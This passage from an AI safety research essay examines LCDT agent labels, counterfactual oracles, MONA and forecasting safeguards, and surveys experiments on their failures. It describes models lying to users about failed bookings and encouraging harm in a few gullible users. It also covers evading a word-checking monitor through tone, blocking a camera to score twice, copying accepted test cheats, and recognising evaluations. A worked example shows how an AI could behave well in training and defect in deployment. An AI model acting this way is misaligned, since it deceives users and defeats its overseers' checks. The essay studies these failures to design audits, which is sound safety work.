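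People who expected more walkers said "yes" more readily. The gap between the groups was widest at the highest noise level, at about 1.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.8 at the lowest. But noise itself pushed people towards "no". When the picture became harder to read, they missed more walkers instead of imagining more of them, whereas a built-in habit of over-detection would have had the opposite effect. Belief in the supernatural, which some theories trace to that habit, did not by itself predict how readily people said "yes".

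Spotting a walker among dots is very different from working out who makes decisions in a company, so this is only indirect evidence about agent labels. But it suggests that people find agents where they expect them and overlook them elsewhere. That would be a problem for LCDT, because unexpected agents are the most likely to lack a label.

Institutions and software are the obvious candidates for agents that people would miss. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* lists symmetry and apparently goal-directed motion among the cues that make people perceive an agent. A robot with a face has both, while a credit committee, a purchasing tool with a clerk working behind it and a program that reprices goods overnight have neither. It is an inference that people would miss these, since none of the experiments asked them to find a committee or a program. However, *Religion and Morality* notes that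 people sometimes attribute events with no clear physical cause to an unseen agent. A tool that behaves strangely might therefore arouse suspicion, but people have no reason to look inside one that works smoothly.

Suppose human labellers miss 1% of the agents they can see and 40% of those hidden behind tools. In an office with 90 visible agents and 10 hidden ones, they miss 4.9% of all agents on average. The chance that they find all ten hidden agents is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Asking more people wouldn't help much if they all tend to miss the same agents.

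Telling labellers to expect many hidden agents would be an easy correction, but Szymanek and colleagues' results suggest it might have little effect. Expectations had a large effect on participants who hadn't worked out the purpose of the study, but almost none on the 26 who had, and labellers would presumably know why they were being told to look harder. An alternative that doesn't depend on anyone's instincts is a list of questions about each tool, such as who reads the message and who chooses the reply.

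### Repairs to LCDT that keep the labels

Several people have proposed changes to LCDT itself. In the comments on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Koen Holtman suggested using a random prior over the AI's own action. His example was the football-playing agent whose stronger shot is to the left, but who shoots right because the goalkeeper expects a shot to the left.

Suppose the agent scores against a keeper with probability 0.4 if both go left, 0.2 if both go right and 0.9 if they go different ways. The keeper has watched earlier shots and dives left as often as he expects the agent to shoot left.

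| Prior on shooting left | Value of shooting left | Value of shooting right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

With the random prior, the agent no longer gains from surprising the keeper and takes its stronger shot. Holtman accepted that his original version had a flaw after someone pointed it out. If the keeper has to move before seeing the ball, there is no arrow from the agent's shot to the keeper's choice, so LCDT cuts nothing and never uses the prior. The idea works only if the keeper learns from past games.

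The random prior affects only nodes that LCDT has cut, so it makes only labelled agents safer. If the graph shows the keeper as a chance node, the AI predicts him with its ordinary model, and the prior has no effect.

Holtman also described cutting the arrows out of a person's decision instead of the arrows into it. The designer can then put a new node in its place that predicts her choice from events before the AI acted. This avoids averaging over the AI's possible actions and could predict her choice better, but the designer still has to know which node represents her decision.

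Shimi and Hubinger considered and rejected a more pessimistic variant, Nash LCDT. The AI still cuts the links from its decision to other agents, but it assumes they will choose whatever gives it the lowest utility. In the office example, it expects the manager to refuse, so an honest report scores 0 and a slanted one scores −1, and the AI writes the honest one. But when it imitates someone, it expects that person to choose at random to frustrate it, so every action looks equally good. Another variant, Nash CDT, keeps the links and lets the hostile agents see what the AI does before they respond. Both variants are pessimistic only about agents that the causal model labels as agents.

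Joe Collman's numbered hierarchy requires more information than ordinary LCDT. In it, an agent at level 1 could plan through an LCDT agent at level 2, which could plan through one at level 3 but not through the agent at level 1.

To use the hierarchy, a designer has to record which nodes are agents, which of those agents follow LCDT, and at what level. The added LCDT labels can be wrong even when the agent labels are right. If the causal model correctly labels the manager as an agent but wrongly records her as an LCDT agent at level 5, an AI at level 1 keeps its link to her and slants the report.

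### Hiding the answer from every reader

A counterfactual oracle avoids having to decide who is an agent by cutting the first link in the chain, between the AI's answer and everyone who might read it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes such an AI, which only answers questions and works as follows.

1. The oracle gives its answer, and a random process decides whether to hide it. Hiding happens rarely, and Armstrong and O'Rourke call it an erasure.
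2. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. People read the answer only after that.
3. If there is an erasure, nobody reads the answer. An automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The oracle's reward is

R = I_E × S(F, *o*)

where I_E is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, *o* is the answer and S is a score such as −(F − *o*)². This score is highest on average when *o* is the expected value of F. Since only erasures earn anything, the oracle does best by stating what it would expect F to be if nobody read the answer. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, because it has no readers in the only case that pays.

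Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. Publishing a forecast changed the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If the forecast was 6, a company that would have made 6 without it made 7.8.

During training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. By the profit rule, a perfect counterfactual forecast is too low by 30% of the original profit once people read it. The counterfactual oracle avoids steering the outcome, but its published forecasts are less accurate as a result. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would instead have predicted 10.5 for the company that would have made 6, and publishing that number would have made it true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

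This design doesn't require labeling any reader as an agent, because an erasure hides the answer from both the manager and the clerk inside the purchasing tool. But someone still has to know everything that can see the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against responding to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle may predict that people will read the second one's answer, and its forecast would then no longer describe a world in which people see no answer.

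The automated judge has to read the hidden answer, and the design assumes that no answer can manipulate the judge. That assumption is reasonable if the judge is a program that subtracts one number from another. But if the judge is a language model that grades a written explanation, the oracle has an incentive to write whatever persuades the judge.

The questions a company can ask are also limited. For example, it can't learn whether a treatment works unless it tries the treatment after an erasure and records the result. Holtman describes a version in which erasures happen only in the model the AI plans with, so people can read every real answer. This is more convenient, but the protection then depends on what the model includes. If the model omits a log file that staff read, the imagined erasure won't hide the answer from them, although a real erasure could if it also removed the file.

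Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts the AI to a list of answers that its designers believe are harmless, such as "yes" and "no". The designers have to judge the answers, but they don't have to label agents. But answers that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. If no one trusts a message longer than 5 bits, two oracles that each supply 5 bits of a 10-bit answer can still send any of 1,024 messages together.

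### Short horizons and human approval

*MONA* cuts by time instead of by agent, and relies on an overseer to judge each step's later usefulness:

score(*a*) = immediate reward(*a*) + overseer's approval(*a*)

Long plans are still possible, but the incentive to follow them has to come from an overseer who thinks each step is a good idea.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned rewards for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write one trivial test ten times. When asked for code to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on high-quality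 tests that it hadn't written.

In another setting, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan using only that summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A separate model monitored the summaries and penalised any mention of nationality.

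Ordinary training took the model above 0.4 with almost no penalties. It learned to describe the same finances favourably for Welsh applicants and doubtfully for English ones, and then to infer the answer from the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's decisions changed. The MONA model stayed near 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions. This shows a planner finding a route that a safeguard missed, since the model used tone to get past a monitor that checked for words.

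In a further experiment with the loans, approval depended on what a frozen copy of a decision-making model did after reading the summary. The model in training soon learned to influence this frozen reader through tone, even though it was still training on one step at a time. The causal test generally counts a frozen policy as a non-agent, so a designer who relied on it would not label the reader an agent, and LCDT would allow the model to influence it in the same way. For choosing labels, whether something reads the message and responds matters more than whether it has goals.

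The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the AI should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the AI can block the camera with one box and then push both in. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculates rates from data the MONA researchers released and adds a test in which a learned model supplies the approval.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
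| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath trained that model for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and it usually failed at the task. It could barely push a box, so it had little chance to cheat with one. Longer training might make the model competent or bring the cheating back.

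In MONA's strongest result in this setting, the researchers started one network from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA training replaced that behaviour with the intended one. Lengthening the planning horizon generally improved performance at first and then led to cheating. The horizon therefore has to be short enough to prevent cheating but long enough, given the quality of the approval, to complete the task.

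In the office, MONA would protect the manager without needing to label her as an agent, if she decided after the AI's step had ended. The AI would gain nothing directly from her approval, or from the approval of anyone else the graph left out. It would still have an incentive to influence the overseer. Suppose the overseer rates an honest report at 6 and a slanted one at 8, or at 0 if she notices the slant. The AI then does better on average by slanting whenever her chance of noticing is below one quarter.

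The length of a step also matters. If a designer treats a whole exchange with the purchasing tool as one step and rewards completed purchases, the clerk's reply falls inside the step, and the AI can gain by lying to her. *MONA* recommends choosing steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

Overseers can also reintroduce missed agents by delegating. *MONA* describes an overseer who uses a prediction market to estimate how well a loan summary will do. The traders might notice the nationality hidden in the summary and predict a high reward without saying how the model would get it. The overseer would then unknowingly approve the trick.

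| Safeguard | What someone still has to identify |
| --- | --- |
| LCDT with a random prior | Every agent |
| Collman's hierarchy | Every agent, whether it follows LCDT, and its level |
| Counterfactual oracle | Everything that can read a hidden answer, and a judge that no answer can manipulate |
| MONA | Where each step ends, and what the overseer's approval depends on |

The oracle and MONA replace a hard question about agency with questions that a designer can often answer by inspecting the system. But both limit what the system can do, since an oracle can answer only checkable questions and MONA gives up strategies whose usefulness its overseer can't recognise. The MONA paper compares these strategies to AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning move that experts at first thought was a blunder. The paper, from early 2025, describes MONA as probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and as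 preparation for much more capable ones.

### Forecasters that care only about the next month

Later work on short-horizon AI hasn't removed the need for labels. *Recursive forecasting* (Arun, April 2026) proposes a way to get long-range forecasts from an AI that cares only about rewards it will receive soon. In August, for example, such an AI has little reason to try hard to predict a November election. So the developers ask it to predict the forecast it will give in September, and reward it in September if it was right. The September forecast is in turn a prediction of its October forecast, which is scored against the election result in November.

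The method is meant to get honest effort from the AI, but it doesn't stop a forecast from influencing the people who read it. Arun imagines several AI labs asking the AI whether their competitors will stay cautious. The AI forecasts that they will speed up, so each lab decides it can't risk falling behind and speeds up too, which makes the forecast come true.

Suppose the labs speed up with probability 0.9 after a forecast that they will, 0.3 after a forecast that they won't, and 0.4 if nobody publishes a forecast. An AI rewarded for accuracy predicts that they will speed up, because that forecast is right 90% of the time and the opposite forecast is right only 70% of the time. A short horizon doesn't help if the labs react within the month, since the next forecast will reflect their reaction.

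Arun mentions LCDT as a possible remedy, but says it has its own problems and would need some modification. In this example, LCDT's answer depends on the prior over forecasts. If the prior gives each forecast a probability of 0.5, the AI expects the labs to speed up with probability 0.6, so it says they will. If the prior gives the "speed up" forecast a probability of only 0.2, the expected chance is 0.42 and the AI says they won't. A counterfactual oracle would use the 0.4 and also say they won't, without needing a prior.

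LCDT would also need an agent label on every lab whose decisions the forecast could change. Labs are institutions, and a causal model could easily combine them into one chance node called "speed of the industry". The AI would then predict as accurately as it could how each forecast would affect that speed, and publish the forecast that starts the race.

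## Looking for the failure in trained AI systems

Nobody appears to have built an LCDT agent, or any other trained system that plans with explicit agent labels. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* works through its test problems on paper, with the labels given. The closest existing systems are the simulated recommender with path-specific objectives and the models trained with MONA, and neither uses agent labels. So there are no measurements of how often a learned causal model would mislabel a person, or of what a real planner would do after such a mistake.

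Experiments on ordinary language models can fill part of the gap. Their training doesn't cut the causal paths that run through people, so their incentives resemble those of an LCDT agent that has failed to label anyone as an agent. The experiments can show whether optimisation exploits people and objects when no rule forbids it. In the labelling threshold, the results are evidence about C_miss, the harm from missing an agent, but not about *p*, the chance that a given node is an agent.

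### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct experiment, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In each round, the model talked to these users, and training then made the approved replies more likely and the disapproved ones less likely. The conversations started from about 128,000 prompts in four settings: therapy-like chats, travel bookings, advice on risky choices, and politics.

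Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking chats, the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to get a bad rating, so the model learned to report that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to make the trip. In the therapy chats, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent.

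At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies, which isn't realistic for therapy. The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, with backgrounds that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and advised everyone else properly. The exact difference between the two groups' backgrounds didn't matter.

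This resembles the earlier argument that a planner will single out whichever person the labels missed. The model learned during training which users to target, without being told, because the highest possible reward required treating the two groups differently.

An average can also hide the problem. If 2% of users are susceptible and a model harms all of them and nobody else, someone who reads 100 random conversations will see two bad ones on average and has a 13% chance of seeing none. Williams and colleagues ran their models on standard public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They often found no change from the original model, and they found none for the model that targeted 2% of users.

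Two attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data improved the benchmark scores but reduced the harm only a little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking chats, however, the resulting model no longer lied about bookings but steered users away from booking at all, which is harder to spot.

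The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of the settings, advice on risky choices, was unrealistic. They argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. The models are also old, though the result held for Google's Gemma 2 models, which were up to three times larger.

Later work hasn't repeated the experiment on real people, which would be expensive and ethically difficult. But some companies train on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that learned to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would give a reply a "Love" reaction. Meta combined this reward with separate ones for helpfulness and safety. The reward model sometimes penalised the chatbot for correctly refusing requests, because users seldom give refusals a "Love" reaction. This is evidence that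 training on real users' approval pushes a model in the same direction as in the simulation, although it isn't evidence of manipulation. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues used real participants but tested a finished model, so they can't show what it would have learned from training on those participants' approval.

### Data that carries more than it says

A dataset can also be a mediating object. One AI writes it, developers train another AI on it, and the second AI makes decisions. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on its traits this way even when the data has no visible connection to them. They called the effect subliminal learning.

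Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it.

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, say, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings with 100 answers to each.

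After training, students sometimes name the teacher's animal far more often than before, but Nief and colleagues found this effect fragile. It depended on the number of weights added in LoRA, a training method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The effect was weak when the addition was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the standing instructions at the top of each conversation. Before training, the student, one of Alibaba's Qwen models, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under Qwen's default instructions, it mentioned wolves in at most 50.4% of its answers with those instructions in place and at most 13.1% with them removed. When the instructions in both training and testing identified the model as ChatGPT, the highest rate was 97.9%.

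Other results suggest that the effect is not limited to LoRA and number lists. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students trained on faithful paraphrases of ordinary text picked up two of five animal preferences strongly, two weakly and one not at all. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a finding that natural-language text can transfer a trait between models with different architectures, which number lists had mostly failed to do. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which tested 30 colour preferences, reports that a student can also pick up a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one. Testing only for the teacher's exact preference could therefore miss some of what transferred.

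The channel can be as narrow as a score. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had one language model score another's answers during reinforcement learning, and the judge's hidden preference passed to the student through those scores. The transfer stopped when they removed the difference in scores between judges with different preferences. They detected no transfer from judges that had the same preference but were trained on different data or built from a different base model.

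Someone tracing routes of influence who reads the number lists will conclude that they carry nothing about animals, and may leave out the arrow from the first AI's tastes to the second AI's choices. Labelling the second AI's choices as decisions closes this route however the influence travels, but the route stays open if the graph shows the second AI as the output of a training script. The experiments show that the route exists, but none showed a teacher AI using it on purpose, so they leave open whether a planner would find it.

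### A shared record and the agents who read it

The largest experimental study of influence between AI agents is *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026). It comprised 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task properly.

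Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could open a file that showed the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, marked "accepted" or "rejected" depending on whether it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed the record's description of it. In one comparison, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did when there was a note below it that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still copied it.

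Open persuasion to cheat had much less effect on the agents than the record did. When the record carried no labels, 54 of 84 agents cheated. When the cheater also recommended the method in a chat message, 53 did, while a warning from an honest agent cut the number to 18. A rule that covered only the conversation between agents would have missed most of what made them cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But this happened on only one of the two problems, and on the other all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

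Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The rates may not carry over to other work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task was a programming problem. Also, no agent was trying to corrupt the others.

The experiments show what an AI could gain by planning through its teammates. A designer who follows the causal test, which generally classes a frozen language model as a device, might label the teammates as non-agents in the causal graph. An LCDT agent with that graph could work out that posting one accepted cheat changes what nearly all of them do next, and it would use this if their cheating helped it achieve its goal. Labelling the teammates as agents removes that incentive, but the agent would still have a reason for the first cheat, because the path from the code through an automatic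 test to "accepted" includes no agent's decision.

### Whether language models could supply the labels

Shimi and Hubinger hoped that a capable AI would learn the concept of an agent by default. Researchers have since looked for a similar concept inside language models, mostly using false-belief stories, in which a character misses a change and still believes what used to be true.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B stories about two people in a restaurant who each fill a container with a drink. They found that the model tags each character, object and drink by its order of appearance and stores the tags together. When asked what a character believes, the model uses the tags to find the right drink. To check this, the researchers copied internal activity from one story into another. When they copied a tag from the middle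 layers, the model named the drink in the position the tag pointed to, an answer that neither story would have produced by itself. This worked consistently across 80 cases, all of which the model had originally answered correctly.

So a model can keep separate records for separate characters, but those records may not be stable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment with two small models in which simple classifiers could recover both a character's belief and the true state of the world from the models' internal activity. The representation of the true state was fairly stable, but the representation of the character's belief shifted with the wording of the prompt, even when the change in wording shouldn't have mattered.

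A more serious difficulty comes from *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026), which compared three kinds of prompt. In one, Alice sees a food truck, drives on, and doesn't see it move to another street. In another, someone photographs the truck before it moves. The third is a few lines of Python in which a variable either keeps an old value or follows a new one. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, largely the same components registered that the belief, photograph or variable was out of date, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87 across the three kinds of prompt.

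Sahin and colleagues also took the signal for "out of date" from the photograph prompts and added it to the model's activity while it processed the belief stories. Adding it pushed the answers towards the old location slightly more than adding the signal from the belief stories did. A labelling tool built on this signal would label a photograph of a food truck much as it labels Alice. The researchers point out that the model may also have belief-specific components that they didn't find, and that their stories were simple.

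Labels can also come from looking for the distinction between people and things. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, gave four small models unfinished sentences such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a thing. The models got both sentences of a pair right 45% to 50% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. On the pairs each model got right, Punzo and colleagues found a set of connections that accounted for most of the behaviour. This set made up under 2% of all connections in Qwen 3 4B and 7% to 13% in the other models. The sets carried over only partly to related tasks.

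Even a perfect version of this detector would detect the wrong category. Its examples of animate nouns were all words for people, like "officer" and "farmer", but the agents most likely to lack a label are committees, companies and tools that rely on a human clerk.

Behavioural studies give mixed evidence about whether models act on what they represent about the other party. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), people playing a repeated game adapted their strategy substantially to the fixed rules of the bot they faced, while language models hardly changed theirs. The models beat one bot by 4.5 wins and lost to another by 6.4. Those models are well behind current ones. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that agents that typically defect in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma can become cooperative when told that their counterpart is similar to them. A model's beliefs about the other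 party can therefore change its choices, at least when someone tells it outright what the other party is like.

None of these studies had a model label the nodes of a causal graph. The evidence supports using a language model to propose labels for people whom a description names, but gives little reason to trust it to find people the description doesn't name.

### An audit for the first labelled system

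Once somebody builds a planner with agent labels, an auditor can borrow methods from these experiments. The first step is to read the labels. In an explicit graph, the auditor lists each node with its label and whoever or whatever sets its value. In a learned model, the auditor has to train a classifier on nodes with known labels, then test it on hard cases such as the clerk behind the purchasing tool, a committee's joint decision, or an out-of-date photograph. The auditor can also easily reword the descriptions to see whether any labels change, since those labels aren't reliable.

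A correct label doesn't help if the planner doesn't use it, so the next test changes one label and keeps everything else the same. In the office example, when the manager is labelled as an agent, the honest report scores 5.5 and the slanted report scores 4.5. If the auditor removes her label, the slanted report should score 7 and the honest report 3. If the scores don't change, either the planner isn't using the label or another label already blocks that route to manipulation.

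The auditor should compare scores as well as actions. In the example with two managers and a 6-point penalty for slanting, removing one label narrows the honest report's lead from 6 points to 1. The AI writes the honest report both times, so an auditor who looked only at the report would conclude that the label had no effect.

Changing one label at a time can also mislead an auditor. Suppose an assistant summarises the report for the manager, and the graph labels both the assistant and the manager as agents. Either label is enough to close the route, so each looks redundant when it is removed alone, but removing both opens the route. A graph with 50 labelled nodes has 1,225 pairs, so an auditor would probably test only pairs that lie on the same route.

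Changing a label in a learned model means altering the model's internal activity, as Prakash and colleagues did when they swapped tags. Any large alteration might change the plan just by damaging the model. Sahin and colleagues controlled for this by comparing each change with a random one of the same size, and a label-change test needs the same control.

The last test changes who receives the AI's output. Vaid's method of holding the cheat fixed and varying one line about it is a good model for this test. The auditor keeps the task, the payoffs and the chances of approval the same, and changes only whether the AI is told that the reader is a person, a program, or a tool that passes messages to a clerk. If slanting the output increases the AI's payoff, and the AI can get that payoff only through the reader's approval, an LCDT agent should behave as follows.

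| Reader | All labels correct | Clerk missed | Everything labelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| Program | Slanted | Slanted | Honest |
| Tool with a clerk inside | Honest | Slanted | Honest |

The program is there to catch false positives. An AI that is honest with all three readers may have labelled everything as an agent, in which case it will also leave the thermostat alone when the room is cold. It may instead have a goal that rewards honesty, so the auditor needs payoffs that make slanting worthwhile. Running the same test on an ordinary language model would show whether it treats people and programs differently, but any difference would come from habits learned in training, since the model has no labels to get wrong.

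Most of Vaid's experiments used 84 agents per condition. If all 84 of an AI's reports to the clerk are honest, its true rate of slanting could still be as high as 3.5%, at 95% confidence.

### When the missed agent is the one watching

All of this assumes that the AI behaves in the audit as it would elsewhere. An LCDT agent whose causal graph does not label the overseer as an agent may behave differently, because it again has a reason to look good to her.

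Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI has a bad goal and, independently, a 10% chance that its causal model fails to label the overseer as an agent. An AI with a good goal behaves well. An AI with a bad goal misbehaves in plain view if its model labels her as an agent, and behaves well otherwise. After the overseer sees good behaviour, the chance of a bad goal falls from 20% to 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%. If the chance of a labelling failure were 50%, the chance of a bad goal would fall only to about 11%, and if the failure were certain, it would stay at 20%. The overseer can therefore rely on her observations only as far as she can rely on the model to label her as an agent.

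The AI also has to know when she is watching. In Shimi and Hubinger's game, defecting earns 1 in training and ends the game, while defecting in deployment earns 4. Let *t* be the AI's probability that it is in training, and assume that it expects to defect once it reaches deployment. With the overseer missed, the two choices score

defect: *t* + 4(1 − *t*)  cooperate: 4*t*

so the AI cooperates whenever *t* is above 4/7. An AI that can't tell the stages apart and puts *t* at one half defects, and gives itself away. One that recognises training with 90% confidence cooperates by 3.6 to 1.3, then defects in deployment. Replacing the overseer with an automatic monitor gives the same sums even if every label is correct, because a program that ends the game isn't a decision-maker and LCDT leaves the arrow into it alone.

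Recent models are good at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy think tank IAPS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified 80% of evaluations correctly, up from 72% for the previous model, but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real use based on the internal activity of each of six models.

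A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one finding that reasoning models behave much the same after saying that they are being tested, and another that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to know that it was being evaluated. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, as Opus 4.6 usually did.

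Tests can also wrongly suggest that an AI has this failure. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has worked out that its actions have no consequences. An auditor who sees an AI deceive a simulated clerk can't be sure that the AI failed to recognise a person, since it may have correctly inferred that the clerk wasn't one.

Varying whether the overseer gets a copy of the AI's work is a more direct check on her label. If an LCDT agent labels her as an agent, it cuts the arrow into her decision whether or not she gets a copy. So as long as the rest of the payoff doesn't depend on what she decides, the copy should make no difference to which report scores higher. If the AI writes a different report when it believes she won't see it, her label is missing or the planner isn't using it. For the AI to believe this, the auditor must withhold the copy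 during ordinary work, without announcing a test.
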